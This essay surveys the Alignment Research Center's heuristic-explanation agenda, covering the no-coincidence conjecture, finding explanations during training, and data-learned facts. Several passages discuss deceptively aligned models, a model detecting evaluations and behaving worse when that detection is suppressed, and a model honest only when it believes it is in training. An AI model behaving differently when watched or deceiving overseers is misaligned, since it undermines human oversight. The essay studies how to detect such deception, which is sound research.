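There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, because the other $2n$ bits can be anything. If the circuit shuffles its inputs as thoroughly as a random permutation would, each of these has a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving an output that ends in $n$ zeros. One should therefore expect $2^{2n} \times 2^{-n} = 2^n$ hits, and the chance of getting none is

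$$\left(1 - 2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 20$, the expected number of hits is about a million, and the chance of none is about 1 in $10^{455{,}000}$. Neyman's suggested method of drawing random circuits would use 8,000 gates at this size. There are fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ ways to build such a circuit, so even someone who examined all of them should not expect to find $P$ by luck.

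Some circuits do have the property, though. The simplest one flips every bit, which turns the $n$ zeros into $n$ ones. ARC's conjecture is that every circuit with $P$ has some structure responsible for it, and that a short message can point the structure out. More exactly, there is a checking algorithm $V$ that takes a circuit and a string of advice, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

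1. For every circuit that has $P$, some advice of polynomial length makes $V$ accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes $V$ accept.

ARC tried simpler versions of the conjecture first. In one, the surprising property was that a circuit always outputs 1, like the circuit Hilton used to illustrate surprise accounting. A checker could handle that version without any explanation, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. The property also isn't always surprising, because many natural ways of drawing random circuits mostly produce ones that ignore their input. In the reversible version, sampling doesn't help once $n$ is large, because hits are too rare to find. Anyone can confirm low average loss on a sample, so a version about loss would have the same weakness as the one about always outputting 1. The reversible conjecture therefore tests the belief behind ARC's work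 on networks, but it isn't a statement about loss.

ARC had also looked at triangles in random graphs with three groups of $n$ points, where points in different groups are joined with probability about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Such a graph has around $n^{1.5}$ triangles on average, with a standard deviation of about $n^{0.75}$. A graph with noticeably more than $n^{1.75}$ triangles is therefore more than $n$ standard deviations above the average, which is an outrageous coincidence. According to a comment under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a fast checker with short advice provably exists in this case. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to learn much from, and moved on to circuits.

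### Why only 99%?

One can show that a circuit lacks $P$ by producing a hit. It is much less clear how to show that a circuit has $P$ without trying every input. This is the difference between the problem classes coNP and NP. In NP, a "yes" answer always has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP a "no" answer does. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, believe that the two classes are different.

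With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. $P$ is hard to certify because any ordinary circuit $C$ with $n$ inputs can be turned into a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of $n$ bits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and flips every bit of $z$ unless $C(x) = 1$. If $z$ starts as all zeros, it stays that way only when $C(x) = 1$, so the new circuit has $P$ exactly when $C$ never outputs 1. A way to certify $P$ would therefore also certify that $C$ never outputs 1, and checking this for an arbitrary circuit is one of the hardest problems in coNP.

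Under the 99% requirement, $V$ can accept a circuit for having structure that *could* lead to $P$, without certifying that $P$ holds. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$. The first $n$ bits then have no effect on whether an input is a hit, so only the $2^n$ settings of the middle $n$ bits matter. Each setting has a $2^{-n}$ chance of producing hits, so on average one setting does, and about 37% of these circuits have none. Those circuits have $P$ by chance, and there is no further reason for it that advice could supply. $V$ still has to accept them, so it will also accept many of the 63% without $P$. The requirement allows this because very few random circuits leave a third of their bits unchanged.

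This makes the conjecture more plausible, but also less useful to ARC. Suppose the advice is a description of the circuit that is at least 8 bits shorter than the standard one, and from which a computer can quickly rebuild the circuit. Fewer than 1 in 128 random circuits can have such a description, because there are too few short strings. If every circuit with $P$ had one, the conjecture would be true, even if the descriptions had nothing to do with strings of zeros. ARC concedes that the advice might not be naturally interpretable as an explanation. It also thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

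The speed of a description matters as well as its length. Any rare property gives an object a short description, since one can list all the objects that have the property and state the object's position in the list. But rebuilding the object from its position could take longer than the age of the universe. Michael Winer's 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center gives a more practical example, AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed together determine all its weights. This description is tiny, but using it requires repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests that an explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

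In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center expects an explanation roughly the size of the network to be enough. The argument again relies on the no-coincidence principle, because it would also be an outrageous coincidence if an object contained far more separate pieces of structure than its size allows for.

### Could anyone settle the conjecture?

ARC expects that nobody will prove the conjecture. Even if it is true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to exclude the extremely small chance that some circuit has $P$ by accident. A more realistic hope is to find a particular checker that seems to work.

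The conjecture would also be hard to refute. A commenter pointed out that a counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits, along with a proof that they all have $P$. But that proof has a fixed length, so it could serve as the advice for every circuit in the family. Neyman agreed that this rules out an explicit counterexample. Someone could still show that every checker must miss some circuit, without identifying that circuit.

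There is a little experimental evidence. ARC picked small reversible circuits at random from those that have $P$, and Neyman reports that it was obvious from looking at each circuit why it had $P$. But structure is easiest to see in small circuits, and he acknowledges that the question remains open for large ones.

The only published progress since then seems to be *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), which came out three weeks after ARC's post. It proves that, given one further plausible assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily strong versions. This suggests that the choice of 99% matters little. The proof doesn't make the weakened form any more likely to be true, and many theoretical computer scientists think that form is false.

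A refutation might lead ARC to change direction. Neyman wrote that it could cause ARC to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, unless the fault lay in the conjecture's wording. ARC had stopped working on the conjecture directly by the time it published it, but the underlying problem remains. In 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into useful advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

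### Facts that are true for no reason

One commenter thought the general principle was almost certainly false. Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements have only absurdly long proofs. ARC answers that a reason need not be a proof, as with the primes. The commenter replied that any formal system of heuristic arguments would have the same kind of limitation. The commenter also cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that often the only way to know what a simple program does is to run it. If a program happens to halt after exactly 100 steps, there may be no further explanation.

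Hilton agreed about programs like that, but said that they aren't outrageous coincidences. It takes 10 bits to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of doing something odd, about ten of them will, and none of those ten needs a reason. A coincidence needs an explanation only when it is much less likely than the number of bits in its description would allow, so ARC chose a property so improbable that no circuit should have it by luck. This replaces Gowers's notion of a natural statement with something ARC can count, which it needs for neural networks. Hilton's rule deals with the halting program, but the commenter was not persuaded that it deals with Gödel. The rule also only identifies which improbable things should have short reasons, without showing that they always do.

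*Competing with sampling* treats unexplained details similarly. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs but only the first ten affect its output, and it outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter, but not a reason for the 49%, which is just luck. An estimator can find that figure by checking the 1,024 cases.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raised harder cases after he left. He and his colleagues had gone through many famous theorems and conjectures, and could nearly always find a heuristic explanation that seemed about as simple as the statement. He was not convinced by what they found for two of the theorems:

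- The Basel problem asks for the sum $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \cdots$, which is exactly $\pi^2/6$.
- Jacobi's four-square theorem gives the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of four squares. The answer is 8 times the sum of those of its divisors that aren't multiples of 4. For the number 5 this is $8 \times (1 + 5) = 48$, counting different orders and signs separately.

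Both theorems have proofs, so there are reasons they hold. Matolcsi doubted that the simplest reasons are as short as the statements. We can't measure the length of an explanation without a formal language for explanations, so the theorems are only weak evidence against ARC's view.

Matolcsi was more worried about the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of $+1$s and $-1$s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but it was still unproved when he wrote in 2025, and ARC could not find even a simple heuristic argument for it.

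The presumption of independence actually points the other way. There are $2^{400}$ ways to fill a 20-by-20 grid. Two random rows of 20 agree in exactly half their positions with probability 0.176, and there are 190 pairs of rows. Treating the pairs as independent gives an expected number of Hadamard matrices of

$$2^{400} \times 0.176^{190} \approx 10^{-23}.$$

Yet 20-by-20 Hadamard matrices exist, and there is a known reason, since one can build them from the arithmetic of remainders modulo 19. Other constructions cover infinitely many other sizes, including every power of 2, but no known reason covers every multiple of 4. As Matolcsi saw it, ARC had committed itself to the view that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. He thought it awkward for a plan to align AI to depend on this. It is awkward, although one unsolved conjecture can't refute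 a principle that allows for undiscovered reasons. A long proof with no simple idea behind it would be stronger evidence against the principle.

Matolcsi's other doubt was about the size of the project. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, but nobody has produced a formal language for them as logicians did for proofs. Doing so would be a revolution in mathematics, and he thought ARC's 2022 paper had not got very far towards it. By the time he left, ARC had paused the general project to work on the parts most relevant to neural networks. A researcher at ARC replied that several of his objections amounted to saying that the goal was daunting and ambitious, and agreed that it was.

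Christiano replied in 2026 by making the claim stronger. In 2025 ARC had been willing to leave some logical facts unexplained, such as a queen in chess being worth about nine pawns. It now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, including how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. Christiano thinks this position is better because it is easier to falsify. If ARC fails to explain a network that plays chess, it can no longer say that the leftover facts never had an explanation.

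## Can an explanation be found about as cheaply as the model itself?

Even if every behaviour of a network has an explanation, someone still has to find it. Christiano called this step the main technical risk in 2022, and in 2026 he still gave it a less than even chance of success. His hope comes from training, where gradient descent finds one good set of weights among an enormous number of possible ones. Perhaps a similar search could find the explanation with a similar amount of compute.

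### Searching alongside training

In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano assumes that researchers already have a formal definition of an explanation and an algorithm that scores candidates. He argues that a computer can then search for an explanation with a good score, just as training searches for weights with a low loss. For example, "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in the output of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. An explanation of this fact might contain as many as 175 billion numbers. Nobody could read it, but a search that can find a model of that size might be able to find an explanation of that size too.

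How well the comparison holds depends on the kind of search. The simplest kind, exhaustive search, tries every candidate. There are $2^m$ candidates for a model that takes $m$ bits to write down, and $2^e$ for an explanation that takes $e$ bits. So if $e \leq m$ and scoring an explanation takes no longer than testing a model, finding the explanation takes no longer than finding the model.

Local search starts from some set of weights, tries small random changes, and keeps a change that lowers the loss. Suppose it takes about a thousand tries to find a helpful change, so the change carries about 10 bits of information. The explanation of the old weights then needs a small correction. If that correction also takes about 10 bits, about a thousand more tries will find it. In that case, a good explanation at one step can be updated into a good explanation at the next. This would be the inductive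 step of ARC's plan, with random networks as the base case.

Christiano has no separate argument for gradient descent, which doesn't try changes at random. He says only that if local search works, gradient descent very plausibly does too. This is a large gap, because developers use gradient descent. An exhaustive search for GPT-3's weights would never finish, so it helps little to know that a search for the explanation would take no longer. Training is feasible because small changes to the weights keep lowering the loss, and nobody has shown that explanations can improve as gradually. In Hilton's circuit, one necessary part of the explanation improved the score by less than a tenth of a bit until the next part was in place.

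A commenter on *Returning to ARC* called the plan a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail, but that it isn't really related to P = NP. The search argument suggests that this is because ARC only needs to explain things that another search has already found, and can use about as much computation as that search did. It doesn't need to solve every search problem that has checkable answers.

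Christiano treats this as a hypothesis about how the effort needed to find a phenomenon and the effort needed to explain it grow as phenomena get more complex. His evidence is that mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. He expects the method of explanation to follow the method of discovery. If gradient descent produced a chess program, it should also find the explanation. Someone who wrote a chess program by hand would have to write the explanation by hand too, but that shouldn't take much more effort than writing the program.

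The historical evidence is mixed, though. The pattern behind the Hadamard conjecture is easy to notice, but it remains unexplained.

### A pattern bigger than the rules

Christiano also gave a counterexample to the idea that explanations are no larger than models. It comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every timestep, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Christiano estimates that these rules take about 200 bits to write down. But some regularity in the grid's behaviour might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, and any explanation would have to include that pattern. The explanation would then be larger than the rules, and there's no limit to how much larger it could be.

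ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a setting for this question. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four timesteps, shifted one cell diagonally. Scientists know only what two sensors report about the grid. Each sensor fires when the single cell it watches is alive, which happens on 0.1% of timesteps. Sensor B is 25 cells diagonally from sensor A. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 timesteps after A on 0.0001% of timesteps, but the scientists see this on 0.01%, a hundred times as often.

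The scientists train a model to reproduce the sensor readings. Suppose it works by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, and then running the rules for 1,000 timesteps. Why does the model get the right number of these "A-B patterns"?

The simplest heuristic argument treats all cells as independent at every step. It gives the share of live cells as 10% at the start, 5% after one step, about 0.75% after two, and nearly zero soon after. The 5% figure is correct, but the 0.75% figure is far too low because the live cells are clustered by then. The argument also treats the two sensors as unrelated, so it can't explain the A-B patterns.

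A better argument accounts for gliders. The chance that the starting grid has a glider at a given place is about 0.004%. The simple argument implies that most of the grid soon empties, so the glider will probably meet nothing, cross A and reach B 100 timesteps later. This gives a rate of about 0.004% for A-B patterns, 40 times the estimate from independence. It's still less than half the true rate, partly because it leaves out gliders that form later.

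A computer can find this argument by filling grids at random and simulating them, without having to work out gliders from the rules. At 0.004% per cell, it would find a glider in about every 25,000 cells. Effects can travel one cell per timestep, so the model needs a grid of around four million cells to get 1,000 timesteps right. That grid starts with about 160 gliders. If gliders were too rare for such a search to find, they would also be too rare to cause most of the A-B patterns. Christiano therefore changed his conjecture. In the new version, finding an explanation should take no more computation than finding the model *and running it*.

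Gliders are too small to be the counterexample he needed. A glider fits in a three-by-three square, so nine bits describe it. A particular arrangement of 250 cells, with a tenth of them alive, has about a 1 in $10^{35}$ chance of appearing at a given place in the starting grid. If it matters to the sensors, smaller, more common arrangements must be developing into it. A search that runs the rules on random grids would also find it, so the repair seems to cover large patterns as well.

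It may still fail because a search can come across a pattern without recognising that it matters. Gliders are easy to recognise because that one idea multiplies the estimate by 40, but a search might come across the pieces of an explanation many times without recognising them if they help only in combination. The repair also relies on the grid being random, so that every run of the model is a search. Most of the structure in a neural network comes from training, which puts it into the weights, rather than arising by chance while the network runs. For that structure, the argument still depends on the unproven case of gradient descent.

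Rare mechanisms are also a problem. ARC imagines that a different pattern, called an acorn, might cause one A-B pattern in every 100 million timesteps. A search no longer than a few runs of the model would probably miss it. This hardly mattered in 2022, when ARC wanted to explain the usual cause and flag everything else. But ARC's plan, as Winer described it in 2026, is to estimate a model's chance of causing a catastrophe and then train the model to reduce that estimate, and a catastrophe may well have a rare cause.

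Christiano claimed only that his conjecture looked plausible and that ARC had found no clear counterexample. He warned that if it is false, the related problem of telling mechanisms apart may be unsolvable too, even with perfectly labelled data.

### How modest is the goal?

Interpretability researchers have tried for years to find explanations inside networks, so their experience gives some idea of how hard this is. In 2022, Christiano called ARC's goal relatively unambitious by the standards of these researchers, who usually want more, such as an explanation that people can understand. He imagined a network with a single neuron that represents that a person is in front of the camera. When the neuron is active, the network predicts a face on screen. Anyone who finds this neuron can explain why the network predicts faces, and can also tell a real person from a picture held up to the lens.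 Christiano doesn't expect real networks to be this simple. But he thought that finding the representation, whatever form it takes, would be the hard part of both tasks, so most kinds of successful interpretability would give ARC what it needs.

He did think ARC's goal could be harder in one way, because an explanation that satisfies people might not qualify as a formal heuristic argument. By 2026 another requirement had become more prominent. Christiano wrote in the comments under *Returning to ARC* that ARC wants an exhaustive, fine-grained understanding of everything a model has learned. As models get bigger, it plans to use more computation rather than drop fine detail, and it is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. He added that ARC can't yet do this for even the simplest networks, including those in AlgZoo, its collection of tiny trained models.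 ARC doesn't require that a human be able to read the explanation, but its goal still seems ambitious overall.

Two large interpretability teams have moved in the opposite direction. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports that the company's team has turned from complete reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure its progress. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of features meant to be interpretable. The rewritten activations never quite matched the originals, and nobody knew how close they had to be. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few of these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team also cites self-repair, in which other parts of a network make up for a part that researchers disable, so the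 experiment reveals little.

Partial understanding has been more useful. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at detecting when it was being tested. Researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with detecting tests. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Google DeepMind's team still considers ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several, and wants to judge it by its results on practical tasks.

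Anthropic's team followed a year later. It had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons given are that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and that staff need to investigate real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems. These reasons make other work more urgent, but they aren't evidence that full understanding is impossible.

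Google DeepMind's experience counts somewhat against ARC, because Christiano had hoped that ordinary interpretability research might supply the explanations, and that now looks less likely. But researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features that people can name, which ARC's explanations don't need. Self-repair is also mainly a problem for experiments that disable parts of a network, whereas ARC calculates from the weights.

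Some interpretability researchers have become more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people gave up too early on studying neurons directly. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job (counting positive and negative activity separately), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain puzzling. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of another model's neurons, by its most generous measure. A companion study to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise finds that neurons can be described concisely and that one can predict when they fire.

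If this is right, it makes Christiano's conjecture more plausible, because an explanation made of one short description per neuron would be smaller than the model. But such an explanation would not be enough for ARC, because describing each neuron's job doesn't give a figure for how often the whole network is right. Winer, of the Alignment Research Center, calls looking for deceptive alignment one neuron at a time an "extremely bad" approach, because deception would lie in how the neurons interact.

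### Does the search hide the hard part?

In 2022 Christiano responded to the charge that ARC's plan is a shell game that hides the hard part of alignment in the search for explanations. He said that a well-posed search problem is itself progress. That answer depended on ARC defining an explanation, and ARC still has no complete definition. It does have a more practical test, the comparison with sampling. Christiano says that ARC's sense of "explain" is precise enough to make it obvious that ARC has not yet succeeded with small networks. This precision is an advantage, because researchers with a looser goal could persuade themselves that they had finished.

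A commenter on *Returning to ARC* made a newer version of the charge, writing that alignment researchers tend to put the difficult questions about human intentions into an abstraction, such as a "catastrophe detector", and then work rigorously on everything else. Christiano answered a similar question by dividing the work into stages. ARC currently explains computations, where it can define precisely what it is asking about. The next stage covers things that people can observe, which are still straightforward to define. The philosophically difficult part is referring to things that people can't define, such as the diamond itself as opposed to the sight of it. He says he has some ideas about that part, but they are far from complete.

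The charge is partly true, because ARC has postponed some of the hard part, though it says so openly. Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda to be the question of what to align a model *to*.

### Scrambled programs

Cryptography gives a more specific reason to doubt that the search can succeed. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program that hides its structure but keeps it working. More exactly, if two programs of the same length give the same output on every input, no efficient method can tell which one a scrambled program came from.

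Suppose that a program always outputs 1 for some simple reason, and someone scrambles it. The original program, the simple reason, and the random numbers used for the scrambling still form a reasonably short explanation, because anyone who has them can repeat the scrambling and check that the result matches. But someone who has only the scrambled program should have no fast way to find any of this. So even if the no-coincidence principle is true, finding explanations could be infeasible.

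This problem matters even if ordinary training doesn't scramble networks this way, because ARC wants methods that would work in the worst case. ARC also plans to train models against its own estimates, and that training could favour any structure the estimates miss. Winer accepts that if a model's weights could be scrambled this way, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case.

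ARC proposes following the model through training and updating the explanation whenever the model learns something, as in the argument about local search. Winer gives the example of a chemical that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. If the model discovers this and no human knows it, an estimator that incorporated the same fact during training could still predict the harm. The same should hold for a rule of thumb about which moves to consider in the board game Go. Winer thinks it's probably infeasible to extract all such facts from a finished model, but likely feasible to collect them as they appear.

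Some people have asked Winer whether this amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest, which Winer considers "very loosely correct". ARC expects that, for economic reasons, developers will use the explanation to align the ordinary network and then deploy that network.

Cammarata gives a small example of how a neuron's history can explain a puzzling result. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected unrelated things. However, this neuron developed in easy stages, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Watching training also helps only if new structure is recognisable when it appears. If a model learned to imitate an already scrambled program, an observer would never see an unscrambled version.

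If finding the explanation takes about as much computation as training, doing both takes roughly twice as much as training alone. A developer who trained a model without looking for an explanation may have to train it again. Copies of the weights saved during training might help, but nobody knows how closely spaced those copies would need to be. Unless the developer can repeat the original run exactly, with the same data in the same order and the same random numbers, the second run will produce a different network, and its explanation won't apply to the first. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights could not use this method.

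## What should be done about facts a model has simply learned from data?

ARC's experiments use random networks whose inputs are drawn from a bell curve, and small trained networks, such as those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, whose inputs follow a simple rule. An explanation can in principle cover everything these networks do, because it all follows from their weights and the way their inputs are generated. The text given to a language model follows no such simple rule, and the model's loss is low partly because it has learned facts about the world from its training data.

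David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who worried about the Hadamard conjecture, thinks these facts are where ARC's plan is most likely to fail. While he worked there, he noticed that the team often put off its hardest questions until it could deal with such facts, and that it had made little progress on the facts themselves. He published this criticism in April 2025, in the first of three posts that ARC recommends to readers interested in objections to its plans.

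### "Barack" and "Obama"

If someone types "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model, it continues with "Obama". An explanation of the model can stop at the fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in the training text. It doesn't need to cover the 2008 US election, the economic conditions that shaped it, and so on back to the Big Bang, because GPT-2 doesn't contain all that history. Matolcsi calls the pattern in the text an empirical regularity, a fact that the model has absorbed from its data and that nothing inside the model explains further.

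An explanation of GPT-2's low loss has to take facts like the one about Obama as given. But one could excuse almost anything a model does, including behaving nicely in every test, as just another pattern from the training data. A deceptively aligned model would pass the same tests, and ARC wanted explanations in order to find such models. It therefore needs a reason to take the fact about Obama as given but not the nice behaviour.

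### Apples and the Moon

In early 2025, ARC didn't plan to draw a sharp line between the two. Instead, a program would build the explanation piece by piece while the model trained, using a manageable percentage of the training compute. A score would measure how much each piece was worth, so the program would tend to find the easiest and most important pieces first. ARC hoped that by the time the compute ran out, the explanation would cover everything that could hide deception. Capacity allocation is the problem of directing effort to the right facts.

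A suitable score would treat "Obama follows Barack" almost as an axiom, so that the program gained nothing by looking into it further. But if a model was deceptive, the score would have to reward the program for splitting the model's good behaviour into smaller claims, such as "the model wants power" and "seeming nice in tests helps it get power". Matolcsi saw no way to get such a score from the statistical models of activations that ARC was working on.

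He gave an example of how a sensible-looking score could go wrong. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has learned no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that just lists them. A score that rewards the better explanation would make the program rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never learned. This could take far more compute than training did, and the program might run out of compute before it got to any deception.

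One could have the program explain only the model's thinking, not its beliefs about the world, but Matolcsi doubted that anyone could separate the two. Some of those beliefs also matter for safety. If a model would attempt a coup on seeing a certain signal, one wants to know what probability it assigns to that signal. The model's thinking may also be full of quirks that the model can't account for, as human psychology is.

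It might be better to explain only what the model itself understands, but Matolcsi worried that this treats the model too much like a person. ARC was then studying small networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what such a network understands. ARC had also considered working backwards from a program that detects catastrophes, but Matolcsi didn't think this brought ARC much closer to solving capacity allocation.

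### Does training already solve the problem?

Mark Xu, a co-author of ARC's 2021 and 2022 papers, replied that one could make the same objections to training. A model doesn't have room to memorise "apples fall", "pears fall" and so on for every object, so it needs a general rule, but it does have to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack". Lowering the loss by gradient descent produces a workable mixture of the two, without anyone specifying which facts to memorise and which to compress. Xu hoped to find a score for explanations that makes the same trade-offs, so that the search for an explanation would treat a fact as basic only if the model had memorised it in training. Deceptive behaviour would not count as basic, because a deceptive model arrives at it by reasoning.

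Matolcsi still didn't see how this would work. He thinks of training as roughly a preference for simple models combined with evidence from data, and he isn't very surprised that this produces a useful picture of the world. But a preference for simplicity doesn't reliably get rid of scheming. A search for explanations has a harder task, because it must always explain scheming, even when scheming doesn't help the model's performance, without wasting effort on the many other things that don't help performance. This seems a strong reply, because training has a loss that measures what developers want from it, and Xu hoped for an equivalent for explanations but couldn't say what it was.

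After he returned to ARC in 2026, Christiano answered Matolcsi with a different picture, in which capacity allocation mostly isn't needed. In place of a single heuristic estimator, which takes a quantity $X$ and an argument $\pi$, ARC now imagines a family of estimators

$$G_m(X \mid \pi),$$

where $m$ is the amount of computation the estimator may use. For a random network, $\pi$ can be empty, and the estimate improves as $m$ grows. For a trained network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for a single $\pi$ of roughly a trillion numbers that describes the structure training put there. The estimator should then be as good at typical questions about that network as it is at questions about random ones. A very specific question may need some extra advice. If it takes $n$ bits to pick out the question, $\pi$ may need another $n$ bits.

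A network's behaviour also has endless details that don't reflect any structure. Christiano's scheme leaves these out of $\pi$. The estimator captures more of them as $m$ increases, so nobody has to rank them by importance beforehand.

This answers Matolcsi's worry about the program spending its budget on the wrong facts, but it requires the explanation to cover everything the model has learned, which ARC can't yet do even for tiny trained networks. Christiano grants that the change makes the agenda look much more ambitious, but he thinks it moves the difficulty into the earlier steps and makes the later ones more plausible.

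### Could ARC avoid real data?

Hilton gave a more modest defence in 2025. He saw the best case for ARC's work in its intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks, rather than in its detailed plan for using explanations. He thought such a framework would probably be useful for something. But the problem of empirical regularities was among the objections that worried him most.

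Matolcsi replied that even this goal requires dealing with empirical regularities. He strongly suspected that they would cause trouble for any method meant to explain a wide range of networks, even ones trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Explaining such networks one at a time might avoid the problem, but he wasn't very excited about that. He asked Hilton for a goal that would avoid it and still have many applications.

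After discussing this with others, Hilton said Matolcsi was basically right that any realistic model that is hard to align will have learned from real-world data. They found one possible exception, estimating the chance of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs. They didn't find it compelling, because the model would still have been trained on real data, its learned facts might still be needed to explain the catastrophe, and few real situations can be defined so exactly. Hilton still thought it easier to work out heuristic explanations first, because the problem of learned facts would then become more concrete, but he agreed that ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent.

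Another commenter suggested training a generator to turn random numbers into realistic inputs, then explaining how the model behaves on the generator's output. This would define the inputs formally, so every question about the model would be purely mathematical. Matolcsi answered that this only moves the problem to the generator, which has to be trained on real data and whose behaviour also needs explaining. The commenter agreed that this difficulty remained.

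### Facts about the data and facts about the model

Christiano now distinguishes between computation and data. He wrote that ARC's earlier willingness to leave the value of a chess queen unexplained was scary, because if that can be a brute fact, it's hard to say why a model's honesty can't be one too. ARC now plans to learn facts without explaining them only if they are about where the inputs come from. One such fact is that "Obama" comes after "Barack", which nothing inside the computer determines. The value of a queen still needs explaining because it follows from the rules of chess and the programs playing.

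It's less obvious whether "model $M$ always behaves nicely when asked" is a fact about the data, since it depends on both the model and its inputs. Christiano imagines a world that produces inputs at random but throws away any on which $M$ would misbehave. In that world, $M$'s good behaviour would be a fact about the data. But stating that fact requires describing $M$, so it is about as complicated as the whole model, and no reasonable learning method would adopt it as a hypothesis. By comparison, the fact about Obama corresponds to a tiny set of the model's weights.

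Christiano therefore wants to prefer simpler facts instead of sorting facts into two kinds. The learned part of an explanation would be a giant list of simple facts about the data, and one should be able to derive the model's performance from these facts by analysing the model's computation.

This could expose deception, as in Christiano's example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. One simple fact about the training data is that nothing in it suggests the model has been deployed. A good enough analysis will show that the model's honesty depends on this fact, and researchers can then ask what the model would do if the fact stopped being true. They couldn't answer this question with an explanation that took the honesty itself as given.

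Some facts a model learns have no explanation simpler than the facts themselves. If the data pairs each input with a random output and a model memorises the pairs, the list of pairs is the only explanation. Christiano argues that misaligned models aren't like this, because misalignment requires internal machinery for things like planning and inference. Such machinery computes its behaviour, so one should be able to derive that behaviour from a smaller set of facts about the data.

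Christiano accepts that this leaves one question about allocating capacity, namely which facts about the data to learn. ARC would represent these facts with the same flexible methods machine learning already uses, trained to predict various intermediate quantities rather than the raw data. The aim is to learn roughly the same facts as the model did. The model learned by lowering its loss, so Christiano thinks that learning everything about the environment needed to predict that loss should capture at least everything the model could have learned.

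This is close to Xu's argument from 2025, but it now applies only to the data. Matolcsi's reply is weaker here, because scheming happens in the model's computation, which ARC would analyse separately. Nobody has tried the search, but for apples and the Moon, two separate facts may well be enough to predict the loss, in which case nothing would lead the search to Newton's theory.

### Learning the inputs from samples

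In the Alignment Research Center's June 2026 overview, Michael Winer describes how ARC might combine the two parts. No analysis of a chatbot's weights can determine how often people ask it for homework help and how often they ask for relationship advice, so one has to look at some conversations and count.

ARC refuses to trust samples of a model's behaviour but accepts samples of its inputs. Winer's rough justification is that gradient descent has heavily optimised the model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Nobody has optimised nature in this way, leaving aside data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples. Researchers can therefore learn about the inputs from samples, as long as they analyse the model mechanistically.

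In Winer's simplest example, the input is a single number $x$, and the goal is to estimate the average of some function $f(x)$ from $T$ samples of $x$. The ordinary method averages $f$ over the samples. If we know that $x$ follows a bell curve, and we know its variance but not its mean, we can instead use the samples to estimate the mean, then calculate the average of $f$ over the resulting curve. The expected squared error still falls in proportion to $1/T$, but it is smaller than with the ordinary method.

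With a variance of 1 and many samples, the squared errors are about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}{T} \quad \text{for averaging} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(x), x)^2}{T} \quad \text{for the fitted curve.}$$

The fitted curve never does worse, and the two are equal when $f$ is a straight line. Here are two other cases, with a true mean of 0:

| Function | Squared error of averaging | Squared error of the fitted curve |
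|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $0.341/T$ | $0.25/T$ |
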